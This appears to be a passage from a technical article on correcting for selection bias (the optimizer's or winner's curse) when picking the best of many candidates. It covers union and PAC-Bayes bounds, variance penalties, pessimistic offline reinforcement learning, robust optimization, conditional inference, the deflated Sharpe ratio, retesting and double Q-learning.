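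Suppose a firm compares ten established designs with a million computer-generated variants, and gives each group half of delta. The penalty for an established design is 3.46 standard errors, compared with 5.80 if all the candidates shared delta equally. The penalty for a variant rises only from 5.80 to 5.92. Including many unlikely candidates therefore need not add much to the penalty for the likely ones. Weighting also works for a list with no fixed end. If the i-th candidate gets a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), the weights of an infinite list sum to one, and the penalty is 3.92 standard errors for the tenth candidate and 7.83 for the millionth.

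The weights resemble a Bayesian prior, but the bounds hold even if the weights are badly chosen. Bad weights only make the penalties for good candidates larger than necessary, whereas a wrong prior makes the forecast wrong, as it did for the analyst who overestimated the spread of true values. The analyst still has to choose the weights before seeing the scores, because giving the winner a large weight afterward removes the guarantee.

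PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to an analyst who picks a candidate at random from a distribution Q. The weights p_i form a distribution P. The KL divergence from P to Q, the sum of q_i log(q_i/p_i), measures how far Q, chosen after seeing the data, is from the original weights.

The proof replaces the union bound with a general inequality. For any function g of the candidates, the average of g under Q is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(g) under P. Take g = λ × error − λ²σ²/2n. Over repeated data sets, exp(g) averages one for every candidate, so its average under P also averages one. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds 1/delta with probability at most delta. Otherwise, for every Q at once,

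average error under Q ≤ (KL + log(1/delta))/λ + λσ²/2n.

With the best λ, the right-hand side becomes σ √(2 (KL + log(1/delta)) / n). The analyst has to fix λ before seeing the data, so complete versions of the bound add a small extra term. If Q picks candidate i with certainty, the KL divergence is log(1/p_i), as in the Occam bound. If Q spreads its choice evenly over the 1,000 best of a million equally weighted candidates, the divergence falls from 13.8 to 6.9, and the penalty falls from 5.80 standard errors to 4.45. But the analyst then gets the average value of those 1,000 candidates instead of the value of the top one.

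### Penalties that depend on variance

Hoeffding's penalty is the same for every candidate because it assumes the largest possible variance. Maurer and Pontil call this a "uniformly blurred view" of the candidates. Chen, Chi and colleagues (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) note that Hoeffding's inequality is often conservative when the real standard deviation is well below that worst case.

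Bernstein's inequality uses the variance, but the analyst doesn't know it. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound replaces it with the sample variance V and pays for the substitution with an extra term. For N candidates with scores between 0 and 1, the penalty is

√(2V log(2N/delta) / n) + 7 log(2N/delta) / (3(n − 1)).

With 100 candidates, 10,000 observations each and delta = 0.05, Hoeffding's penalty is 0.019 for every candidate. The empirical Bernstein penalty is 0.006 for a candidate that succeeds 99% of the time, because its variance is tiny, and 0.022 for one that succeeds half the time. The saving depends on having plenty of data. With 100 observations each, the extra term in the empirical Bernstein penalty is 0.195 on its own, as large as Hoeffding's entire penalty.

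Maurer and Pontil turn the bound into a selection rule called sample variance penalization, which picks the candidate that minimizes average loss plus λ times its estimated standard error. They also raise an objection to the rule, asking why it should reject the more variable of two candidates with the same average loss when that candidate's estimate is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

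If some best candidate has zero variance, the regret of their rule falls in proportion to 1/n. They also give a case where the regret of choosing by the raw average falls no faster than 1/√n. To see why, suppose one candidate scores exactly 0.5 every time, and another scores 0 or 1 on each observation and has a true value one standard error below 0.5. The second candidate has the higher average about 16% of the time, however large n is. With a penalty of three standard errors, it ranks first about once in 30,000 times.

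The same penalty does harm when the erratic candidate is better. If its true value is one standard error above 0.5, choosing by the raw average picks it 84% of the time, and the penalized rule picks it 2%. The guarantee is strong only when at least one very good candidate is also easy to measure.

### Choosing a policy from old logs

Precision varies most when the data come from someone else's decisions. For example, a website's logs record which ad the old system showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked, but not what would have happened with another ad. An analyst wants to use the logs to choose a new policy, a rule that assigns each visitor a probability of seeing each ad.

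The standard estimate reweights the logged results. If the new policy would show an advertisement with probability 0.5 and the old system showed it with probability 0.1, each logged result for that advertisement counts five times. The estimate is unbiased if the old system had some chance of making every choice the new policy might make, but it can be extremely noisy. If the old system showed an advertisement to 1% of visitors and the new policy would show it to everyone, the standard error is about ten times what it would be if every logged visitor had seen it.

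Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, first limit the noise by capping each weight at some maximum M, which biases the estimate. They then apply Maurer and Pontil's bound for infinite classes. Writing Q for log(10 × covering number/delta), they prove that with probability at least 1 − delta, every policy in the class has

true loss ≤ estimated loss + √(18 × variance × Q / n) + 15MQ / (n − 1).

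The covering number measures the breadth of the whole class, so Q is the same for every policy. Rankings change because the variance of the reweighted losses is low for policies close to the old system and high for those that rely on rarely shown choices. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore train a policy to minimize its estimated loss plus λ × √(variance/n). In theory, a broader class calls for a larger λ, but they choose λ with validation data instead of calculating it from Q. On several tasks that involved assigning multiple labels to each item, they reported substantially better robustness and generalization than existing methods. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) restates the bound and points out that its remaining error shrinks like 1/n when the variance is small enough.

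Their method also needs the right scale for losses. If losses run from 0 to 1, a policy that avoids every logged choice has an estimated loss of zero, the best possible, and a sample variance of zero. Swaminathan and Joachims rescale losses to run from −1 to 0, so that zero becomes the worst possible estimate. Even then, if λ is too large, every policy with any data scores worse than zero, and the method picks the policy that avoids every logged choice. The sample variance measures only the noise in the choices the old system made. If the old system always made the same choice for a given visitor, even unlimited logs can't show what another choice would have done.

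*Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) lists other ways to reduce the noise, such as combining reweighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes, or dividing by the total weight.

### Decisions over many steps

Offline reinforcement learning extends the problem to sequences of decisions, such as a course of medical treatment. The learner has a fixed set of records and can't run new trials. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace the main danger to "spurious correlation", their term for the optimizer's curse. An action with one lucky trial can look better than an action with many ordinary trials.

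For a single decision, their remedy is to give each action a penalty Γ and choose the action with the highest estimate minus penalty. The penalties are large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its Γ of the true value. The chosen action's true value is then at least its lower bound, which is at least the best action's lower bound, which is at least the best action's true value minus twice its Γ. The regret is therefore at most twice the best action's Γ, however poorly the records cover the other actions. Choosing by raw estimate limits the regret only to the best action's Γ plus the chosen action's Γ, which is often large because the chosen action is often the least tested.

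Suppose one action is worth 1 and has 100 trials, 100 others are worth 0 and have one trial each, and the error in a single trial has standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 estimates averages 2.51, so choosing the highest raw estimate almost always selects a worthless action. The union-bound penalty is 3.90 for each action with one trial and 0.39 for the good one. After subtracting these penalties, the good action has the highest score nearly every time.

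For problems with many steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step. At each step they estimate an action's immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, subtract the penalty Γ, and pick the action with the highest result. They prove that the regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet along its path. Chen and colleagues similarly measure the quality of the records by the largest ratio between how often the best policy would visit a situation and how often it appears in the records. The ratio is one when the records match the best policy exactly.

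The breadth of this search depends on whether the analyst bounds whole policies or individual action values. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, there are 10^2000 policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 4,600. Bounding the value of each action in each state at each step takes only 20,000 bounds, and the logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9. But the value of the next state is also estimated from the same records. The concentration bounds that Chen and colleagues use require the set of possible value functions to be independent of those records, so the union bound has to cover a set of functions fixed in advance.

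Jin and colleagues give an explicit penalty for problems where the rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The penalty is proportional to dH√log(2dHK/delta) times a measure of how little the records cover the action's features, where H is the number of steps and K is the number of recorded sequences. The formula does not include the number of states, so the search can cover infinitely many. They add that splitting the sample can reduce the factor d.

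### A worst case over distributions

Another way to be pessimistic is to allow for error in the data as a whole. The analyst considers every distribution of outcomes close to the observed one and gives each candidate its lowest mean among them. This set of distributions is called an ambiguity set. A common choice is a ball containing every distribution within a KL divergence r of the observed one.

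This produces nearly the same penalty as before. Shifting a normal distribution's mean by t changes it by a KL divergence of t²/2σ², so a ball of radius r allows the mean to fall by at most

σ√(2r) = √(2r × variance).

For other distributions the formula is approximate. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a theorem that holds to leading order in r and requires bounded losses. Setting σ√(2r) equal to the union-bound penalty gives

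r = log(N/delta) / n.

For 1,000 observations and delta = 0.05, the radius r is 0.0053 with ten candidates and 0.0168 with a million. The radius grows with log N because the penalty is proportional to the square root of r.

*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) describes the worst case as a correction for the optimism of sample averages. Applied to an investment portfolio, it approximates the classic rule of trading expected return against variance. Using a ball is easier computationally than subtracting the standard error directly. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) explains that a variance penalty can create many local optima, whereas the worst-case problem stays convex if the original loss is convex. Every local optimum of a convex problem is also a global one, so a computer can search an infinite class efficiently.

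A ball large enough to contain the true distribution is safe, but it is usually much larger than necessary. If outcomes can take k values, the ball must allow for errors in k − 1 probabilities, so its radius is c/(2n), where c is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 possible outcomes, c is 30.1.

In *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Lam (2016) tested this with a simulated shop that had 30 past observations of demand and wanted a 95% interval for its expected loss at one stock level. Over 1,000 repetitions, the interval contained the true loss 99.6% of the time with five possible levels of demand, and every time with ten or more. Lam then used the percentile for one degree of freedom, 3.84, because the shop needs to estimate only one number, and coverage fell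 to between 94.1% and 95.4%. With 20 possible levels of demand, the larger ball makes the penalty about 2.8 times too big.

The smaller ball usually doesn't contain the true distribution. If demand is continuous, it never does, because the ball contains only reweighted versions of the observed data. The bound still works because it needs only some distribution in the ball whose mean is at least as bad as the true mean. A reweighted sample can match the true mean without matching the rest of the distribution. This is a large-sample result. With continuous demand, Lam's coverage was 91.9% with 20 observations and 94.5% with 50.

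A shop choosing among many stock levels needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Lam replaces 3.84 with the 95th percentile of the largest squared error across the stock levels, where each error is measured in its own standard errors. For N candidates, this percentile is at most 2 log(2N/delta) by the union bound, with the 2 inside the logarithm because Lam's intervals are two-sided. The radius is then at most log(2N/delta)/n, almost the same as the value derived above. The ball's size depends on how many candidates the analyst compares and how strongly their errors are correlated, rather than on how many outcomes the data can take.

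### What the guarantee leaves out

The lower bound is a poor forecast of the winner's true value. In the earlier pool, where true values and errors both have standard deviation 1, the winner of 100 candidates is worth 1.77 on average, but its bound averages −0.35. With a million candidates, the winner is worth 3.44 on average and its bound averages 1.08. In both cases the bound is on average more than two standard errors too low. An analyst who compares the bound with a default will often reject a winner that is better than the default, as happened earlier with the deduction of √(2 log N).

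The extra pessimism protects against the least favourable true values. A firm that will run many similar searches can estimate what the true values usually look like and avoid much of that pessimism. The case for accepting it is stronger when adopting a bad candidate could do serious harm and nobody knows how common bad candidates are.

Theory often leaves the size of the penalty open as well. Jin and colleagues' formula includes an unspecified constant. In *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023), Zhou, Qi and colleagues tried values of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 in a two-treatment simulation and found that regret was highly sensitive to the choice. A small constant failed to protect against poorly covered treatments, and a large one over-penalized when the records covered both treatments well. Their alternative derives the lower bound from a Bayesian model's 90% or 95% credible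 set, which avoids tuning the constant but again requires a prior.

The derivation also assumes that the analyst knows σ, the scale of the errors, and underestimating it causes more bounds to fail in a wider search. If σ is twice the assumed value, the penalty of 3.26 assumed standard errors for ten candidates is only 1.63 actual standard errors, and at least one bound fails about 41% of the time if the errors are independent. For a million candidates, the penalty of 5.80 assumed standard errors is only 2.90 actual ones, and about 1,900 bounds fail on average.

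The logarithmic penalty is valid only if large errors are very rare. If the analyst knows only that the variance is σ², Chebyshev's inequality gives a penalty of σ√(N/(delta × n)), which is 14 standard errors for ten candidates and about 4,500 for a million. Collecting more data reduces either penalty, but it can't remove an error that all of a candidate's observations share, such as a test that rewards the wrong thing.

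## Charge for the effective number of competitors

The union bound bases its penalty on the number of candidates, regardless of what they are. Suppose an analyst scores 1,000 copies of one design on the same data. The estimates are all identical, so it doesn't matter which copy wins, and the average overstatement is zero. The formula still deducts 4.45 standard errors at delta = 0.05, compared with 2.45 for a single candidate. It deducts the same amount when one design leads and the other 999 are different designs too far behind to win.

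The alternative is to base the penalty on the effective breadth, which is the number of independent, closely competing candidates that would produce the same selection effect. This number is hard to measure.

### How much the choice depends on the errors

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replace the count of candidates with the mutual information I between the estimates and the choice, which measures how much knowing the estimates reduces uncertainty about the choice. I is zero if the analyst commits to a candidate before seeing any data. If the analyst always picks the highest score, I equals the entropy of the winner's identity, the sum of p_i log(1/p_i), where p_i is how often candidate i would win in repeats of the whole study with new data.

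Their result is

average overstatement ≤ e√(2I),

where e is the standard error of each estimate (Russo and Zou write σ).

The proof uses the same inequality as the PAC-Bayes bound. Let Δ_i be candidate i's average error in the studies that it wins, and let D_i be the KL divergence between the distribution of its estimate in those studies and the distribution over all studies. For any λ, the inequality gives λΔ_i ≤ D_i + λ²e²/2, and setting λ = Δ_i/e² gives Δ_i² ≤ 2e²D_i. The average of the D_i, weighted by p_i, is at most I, because I is the same average computed with all N estimates, and leaving out estimates can't increase a KL divergence. So the weighted average of Δ_i² is at most 2e²I. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the square of the weighted average of Δ_i is also at most 2e²I, which completes the proof.

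The errors may depend on one another in any way, but their tails must be no heavier than a normal distribution's. With N independent candidates of equal value, every p_i is 1/N, I is log N, and the bound becomes the familiar e√(2 log N). When the candidates differ, exp(I) replaces N in this formula.

Suppose one of 1,000 candidates is so far ahead that it wins 99% of the time, and the others share the remaining 1% equally. Then I is 0.125 and exp(I) is 1.13, so the search counts as barely more than one candidate. The bound is 0.50 standard errors, compared with 3.72 if all 1,000 candidates are counted. With independent normal errors the actual overstatement is only about 0.06, so even the smaller bound is several times too high. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, of which 999 were worth zero and one was worth between 1 and 4 standard errors. Both the overstatement and the bound fell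 as that candidate's value rose.

A search can also examine a lot of data without using any information about the errors. Suppose a biologist measures thousands of markers and reports the average reading of the one that varies most. In normal data the sample mean and sample variance are independent, so the choice carries no information about errors in the averages, and I is zero. The reported average is unbiased however many markers the biologist measures. Choosing at random among the top-scoring candidates also lowers I.

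Russo and Zou prove a partial converse for independent normal errors. The winner's average squared error, in units of e², is at least I/8 − 2.5, so a choice that uses a lot of information must produce large errors on average. But this bound is positive only when I exceeds 20, which takes nearly 500 million evenly matched candidates.

### Near-copies

Candidates often share much of their error, for example because they all face the same test questions. Suppose each error is the sum of a shared part with variance ρe² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)e², so that any two errors have correlation ρ. The shared part moves every score by the same amount. It therefore has no effect on which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts cause a selection effect, and their standard deviation is e√(1 − ρ). If the true values are equal, the average overstatement is

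e√(1 − ρ) × M_N,

where M_N is again the average of the highest of N standard normal draws. At ρ = 0.9 this is about a third of the overstatement with independent errors. The table shows how far the effective breadth of a million candidates falls.

| Correlation of errors | Overstatement, in standard errors | Independent candidates with the same overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.86 | 1,000,000 |
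| 0.5 | 3.44 | about 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | fewer than 2 |

The mutual-information bound misses this reduction if the analyst applies it directly. Each of the million candidates is still selected equally often, so I remains log N. Russo and Zou give a more extreme example, in which the value of one estimate determines which of several unrelated estimates the analyst reports. The mutual information is large but the overstatement is zero. The gap arises because one step of the proof leaves the other estimates out of the comparison. In the equal-correlation case, the analyst can close it by first removing the shared part of the errors, which restores the factor √(1 − ρ).

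Shared error still matters for a lower confidence bound, because the winner's estimate contains it. With 1,000 candidates of equal value and independent errors, a 95% lower bound requires a deduction of 3.9 standard errors. With errors correlated at ρ = 0.9, it requires about 2.6, so the deduction falls by a third while the average overstatement falls by two thirds.

In real lists some pairs of candidates are much more alike than others. Chaining accounts for similarity at every scale when setting the charge. The distance between two candidates is the standard deviation of the difference between their errors. The analyst picks a few representatives so that every candidate is fairly close to one of them, then a larger set that lies closer, and so on. The winner's error is the error of a coarse representative plus a series of steps to finer ones. There are many fine steps, but each is small,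 so the largest is small too. The total charge is at most a constant times the sum, over the levels, of the distance at that level times the square root of the logarithm of the number of representatives. For example, suppose a million candidates fall into 1,000 families of 1,000 near-copies, with a correlation of 0.99 inside each family and none between families. The families add at most 0.995 × √(2 log 1,000), and the differences within them at most 0.1 × √(2 log 1,000,000). The sum is 4.2 standard errors, while the corresponding bound for a million independent candidates is 5.3. The winner's actual average error is about 3.5, the same as for about 3,000 independent candidates.

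### Letting the scores show the competition

These calculations require the true gaps and correlations, and analysts rarely know the gaps. Andrews and colleagues instead use the scores to judge how close the contest was. Suppose the errors are independent and normal with a known standard error. The winner's score must have beaten the runner-up's. So, among studies with the same winner and the same scores for everyone else, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's score. Write x for the winner's score and x₂ for the runner-up's. The analyst's estimate is the true value v that makes x the median of the cut-off distribution:

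Φ((v − x)/e) / Φ((v − x₂)/e) = 1/2.

This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing 1/2 with 0.05 gives a 95% lower bound. The table shows both deductions in standard errors.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Deduction for the estimate | Deduction for the 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.84 | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 6.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 3.19 |
| 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.94 |
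| 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.69 |

N doesn't appear in the formula, because only the runner-up matters among the other candidates. With a lead of three standard errors, the lower bound is almost the same as for a candidate named in advance, but with a lead of 0.1 the deduction is extremely large. Near-ties are common when the candidates are equally good, since the best of 100 leads the second best by only 0.36 standard errors on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, points out that the intervals can become infinitely long when the best options are close.

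Andrews and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid method. The analyst uses a small part of delta, such as a tenth, for intervals that hold for every candidate at once, then does the conditional calculation using only true values inside the winner's interval. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains why this works. Whenever the simultaneous intervals hold, every score is reasonably close to its true value, so the conditional calculation doesn't produce an extremely large deduction. With 100 candidates, delta = 0.05 and two-sided simultaneous intervals, the deduction for the lower bound can't exceed about 4.1 standard errors. The hybrid deducts slightly more for a clear leader, 1.69 standard errors instead of 1.64. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it holds on average over the candidates that might have won, not for each one separately.

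The conditional and hybrid methods require roughly normal errors and a covariance matrix that the analyst knows or can estimate. The zoom correction in Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) needs only a limit on how likely large errors are for each candidate, and the errors can depend on one another in any way.

The method tests each possible list of true values against the scores. For a given list, it allows each candidate an error of up to w or half the gap between its true value and the best one, whichever is larger. If every error stays within its allowance, a candidate whose half-gap exceeds w can't outscore the best one. These larger allowances use almost none of delta, leaving nearly all of it for the close competitors. The method picks the smallest w for which the chance of any error exceeding its allowance is at most delta. It then keeps every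 list consistent with the scores, and the winner's interval runs from its lowest value on those lists to its highest. Zrnic and Fithian prove that this search can be reduced to trying values for the winner alone.

When all the candidates tie, w equals the penalty that covers all of them at once. As the gaps grow, it falls to the penalty for a single candidate. Suppose a million candidates have normal errors, ten are tied at the top, and the rest trail by 25 standard errors. The union bound gives a two-sided 95% interval of 5.45 standard errors on either side of the winner's score. The zoom correction gives 2.81, the same as a union bound over only the ten tied candidates.

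But candidates have to trail the winner by a long way before they stop adding to the correction. In the version that uses a union bound, the lower end of the interval doesn't improve until the worst candidate trails the winner by more than four times the union-bound penalty. With 100 candidates, that threshold is 13.9 standard errors. In the earlier pool, where true values and errors both have standard deviation 1, the gap between the best and worst of 100 scores averages only 7.1 standard errors. The zoom correction would therefore usually not improve the lower end, which is the end that matters for a pessimist. An analyst who knows the joint distribution of the errors can calculate w by simulation, which helps most when the errors are highly correlated.

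Zrnic and Fithian compared the methods on simulated searches with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. Conditional intervals were often very wide and varied a lot from run to run. Hybrid intervals were about as wide as the zoom intervals, but became more conservative with many candidates because their first step still corrects for every candidate. Their earlier method, from *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), uses part of delta to rule out clear losers before correcting for the rest, and its intervals were never narrower than the zoom intervals. It did worse than the hybrid method in every simulated setting in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024).

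They also tried the zoom correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Each vote affects two models' scores, so the errors depend on one another in a way that is hard to model, which makes the conditional and hybrid methods difficult to apply. With win rates, the union bound left nine models that might truly be the best, and the zoom correction left six. With Bradley-Terry scores, which estimate each model's strength from the pairwise results, the union bound left two and the zoom correction left one.

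### Estimating the overstatement itself

Someone who needs a forecast may prefer to estimate the winner's overstatement and subtract it. Finance has a well-known tool for this because computers can test thousands of trading strategies on the same price history. Analysts usually rank strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects the winner's ratio for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution.

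They first estimate how high the best Sharpe ratio would be if all the strategies were worthless. This benchmark is √V × M_N, where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the N trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then the probability

Φ((S − benchmark) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃S + (g₄ − 1)S²/4)),

where S is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and g₃ and g₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of its returns. A value near one means that luck alone would rarely produce so good a winner.

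For example, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed daily returns has a standard error of about 0.45. If the strategy was the only one tested, the formula gives more than 99.9%. If it was the best of ten independent strategies, the benchmark is 0.69, the best ratio expected if all ten were worthless, and the result is 96.5%. With 100 strategies, the benchmark rises to 1.12 and the result falls to 80%.

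The value of N therefore matters a great deal. Strategies are often variations on one idea, so Wikipedia's *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* defines N as the number of effectively independent trials. But V, the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, also reflects correlation. If every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ, the spread of the Sharpe ratios already shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so the full count is the right N, and reducing N as well counts the correlation twice. Reducing N makes sense when the trials form clusters. When the strategies really differ in quality, V includes those differences and makes the benchmark too high. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) describes a similar remedy, a "haircut" on the reported Sharpe ratio to account for multiple tests, together with a minimum profit that a strategy must earn to count as significant.

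In a related proposal from the late 1990s, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that a machine learning program's penalty should depend on the number of hypotheses it evaluates, not the number it could express. Suppose a program evaluates 5,000 decision trees out of 10³⁰ possible ones. At delta = 0.05, the union-bound penalty for all the possible trees is 2.5 times as large as the penalty for the 5,000. The smaller penalty is safe if the program fixes its list of 5,000 before seeing the data. It may be too small if early results determine which trees come next, since different data would have led the program to a different 5,000.

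Many decisions have no finite list of candidates to count. An investor dividing money among 40 assets, for example, has infinitely many options. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) estimates the bias by measuring how much each observation shifts the decision toward what would be best for that observation alone. The paper measures performance as cost, so the curse makes the chosen decision's cost look too low.

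Let θ be the numbers that determine the decision and h the cost of the decision on one observation. The influence of an observation is the rate at which the fitted θ moves when that observation gets more weight. The distance between the fitted θ and the best possible θ is roughly the average influence of the n observations. Multiplying that distance by the average slope of the cost gives a sum over n² pairs of observations, divided by n². Pairs of different observations cancel on average, and only the n pairs that match an observation with itself remain. The correction to add to the average sample cost is therefore

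−(1/n) × average of (slope of h × influence).

The formula is exact in a simple case where the decision is a list of 40 numbers and its cost is the squared distance from an observation, summed over the 40 numbers. If each value has variance 1 and there are 100 observations, the best choice for the sample is the sample mean, whose cost averages 39.6 on the sample and 40.4 on new data. The formula gives the difference, 2 × 40/100 = 0.8. The correction grows in proportion to how many numbers the analyst fits, even though there are infinitely many possible decisions. If the cost is the negative log-likelihood of a correct statistical model, the correction becomes the number of parameters divided by n, as in the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. Constraints on the decision make the correction smaller.

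Iyengar and colleagues tested their criterion by using it to choose the radius of an ambiguity set, like those in the previous section, for a 40-asset portfolio with 100 observations. The raw sample average underestimated the portfolio's cost, and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it because the portfolio was fitted on less data each time. The new criterion tracked the true cost closely enough to find the best radius. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the portfolio once for each observation, performed similarly but took far more computation.

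The criterion relies on an approximation around a single best decision. It assumes that the fitted decision settles near one optimum as the data grow and that the expected cost is smooth with real curvature, so it doesn't apply directly to linear costs. It therefore suits tuning a portfolio but not choosing among thousands of unrelated designs with nearly equal scores.

### When nobody knows the effective number

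Effective breadth depends on the true values and the correlations, so the analyst has to estimate it from the same noisy data. Russo and Zou estimated I for one regression procedure by resampling the data. Like the parametric bootstrap, resampling treats part of the winner's luck as a real lead, so it underestimates the effective breadth. Mistakes about correlation can be especially serious. With a million candidates, an analyst who believes that ρ is 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will correct for ten competitors instead of 2,000 and deduct 1.9 standard errors too little. The zoom correction avoids this problem by allowing for every set of gaps consistent with the scores, so it also corrects for candidates that trail by many standard errors.

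Sometimes there is no raw count to start from. Russo and Zou imagine an analyst called Bob who has data on 2,000 genes and on patients' weights at three times. He looks at some graphs, decides to study the weight change between the second and third times, drops half the genes because they are hardly active, and reports the gene most correlated with that change among the remaining 1,000. His notes might show 1,000 comparisons, but with different data he could have chosen any of three weight changes and any of the 2,000 genes, a total of 6,000 possible results. Correcting for all 6,000 is safe and raises the penalty, √(2 log N), only from 3.7 to 4.2 standard errors.

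This reply works only if the search has few enough possible endings. If the searcher uses each result to design the next candidate, and each of k results sends the search one of two ways, there are up to 2^k possible endings. The logarithm of that number is 0.69k, so the bound on the overstatement grows with √k instead of √(log k). For k = 100, it is 11.8 standard errors instead of 3.0. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) shows that the worst cases are this bad. A complete record of the 100 candidates tried wouldn't reveal the problem, because the charge depends on what the searcher would have done with other data.

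Russo and Zou propose limiting the information that reaches the searcher. Whoever holds the data adds random noise to every result before releasing it. If the estimates have a joint normal distribution and the noise has twice the standard deviation of the estimates' errors, each released result reveals at most ½ log(1 + ¼), or 0.11, about those errors. These amounts add up, so after 20 results I is at most 2.23. The result that the searcher reports is then too high by at most 2.1 standard errors on average, even if it is one of a million possible results and nobody knows how the searcher chose it. The drawbacks are that the searcher works from noisier results and may pick a worse candidate, and that someone else has to hold the data and stop releasing results when I reaches its limit.

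## Measure the winner again on fresh data

Adding noise to every result helps when an analyst has only one set of data, but measuring the winner again is simpler if more data can be collected. The fresh data played no part in choosing the winner, so their errors average zero, just as they would for a candidate named in advance. With m new observations, each with an error of standard deviation σ, the new estimate has a standard error of σ/√m whether the winner beat ten rivals or a million.

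In the earlier pool with s = e = 1, the winner of 100 candidates scores 3.55 on average. A second measurement of the same precision averages 1.77, which is the winner's average true value. If each candidate needs its own measurements, as in drug screening, retesting the winner adds only 1% to the number of measurements.

A 95% lower bound based on the new estimate deducts 1.64 standard errors, but from a lower score, and in this pool it averages 0.13. Deducting 3.28 standard errors from the original score, the exact penalty for 100 independent normal errors, leaves a slightly better 0.27. The retest's advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to know N, the correlations between candidates or how often extreme errors occur. If σ is twice the assumed value, the bound from one fresh estimate fails about one time in five however wide the search was, whereas simultaneous bounds fail more often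 as the search widens.

An analyst with a trustworthy prior should use both scores. In this pool the posterior mean is a third of their sum, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 1 for the second score alone.

### Splitting the data

Sample splitting gets fresh data from an existing set. Before the search starts, the analyst sets aside some of the observations (the holdout), chooses a winner using the rest, and then estimates the winner's value on the holdout. The choice is worse because it uses less data. In the same pool, choosing with half of the observations doubles the error variance and lowers the average true value of the winner of 100 from 1.77 to 1.45. The holdout estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 1.41, so the 95% lower bound averages −0.88. Splitting works well for someone who needs an unbiased forecast and has plenty of data, but poorly for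 someone who needs a tight bound from scarce data.

Cross-fitting uses every observation for both choosing and evaluating. The analyst chooses on half A and evaluates on half B, then chooses on B and evaluates on A, and averages the two results. Each result is an unbiased estimate of the value of the winner it evaluates. But the halves may have different winners, so the average estimates the value the search typically finds with half the data, which may not be the value of any one candidate. When both halves pick the same candidate, the average equals that candidate's ordinary score on all the data and tends to be too high, whereas it tends to be too low when they disagree. An analyst who acts only when the halves agree therefore reintroduces the optimizer's curse.

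The same idea, called the double estimator, corrects Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation by trial and error. After an action, Q-learning moves that action's estimate toward the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate among the next available actions, where γ is a discount factor below one. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates is a small search, and the resulting overestimate carries over into the estimate for the previous situation. Suppose every situation offers three worthless actions, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1 around an average of b. The highest of the three estimates averages b + 0.85, so b = γ(b + 0.85). With γ = 0.9, b is 7.6, although every action is worth zero.

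Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, learned from different experience. To update A, it finds the next action with the highest estimate in A but uses B's estimate of that action's value:

target = reward + γ × B's estimate of the action that A ranks highest.

It updates B the other way round. In the example, b is now zero. When actions differ in value, the double estimator underestimates the best action's value. With three actions worth −1, 0 and 1 (Smith and Winkler's example with a spacing of 1.0) and a standard error of one for each estimate, the highest single estimate averages 1.22, which is 0.22 too high. The double estimate averages 0.68, and the shortfall of 0.32 is the regret from A not always ranking the best action first.

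### Breadth against repetition

With a fixed budget, every repeat measurement uses up one that could have gone to a new candidate. Suppose the analyst spreads B measurements evenly over N candidates. Each candidate gets B/N of them, so the variance of its estimate's error is σ²N/B. Putting this into the earlier formula for the winner's average true value gives

M_N × s² / √(s² + σ²N/B).

The table uses s = 1, σ = 10 and B = 1,000.

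| Candidates | Measurements each | Winner's average true value | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 67 | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| 30 | 33 | 1.02 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.76 | 7.56 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.32 | 32.25 |

The best breadth is now about 13 candidates, and any number from 10 to 20 does almost as well. Beyond that, M_N grows only like √(2 log N), while the denominator grows like √N. In the earlier examples a wider search was always better because extra candidates took no resources. With four times the budget or half the noise, the best breadth rises to about 30 candidates and the winner's average true value rises to 1.54.

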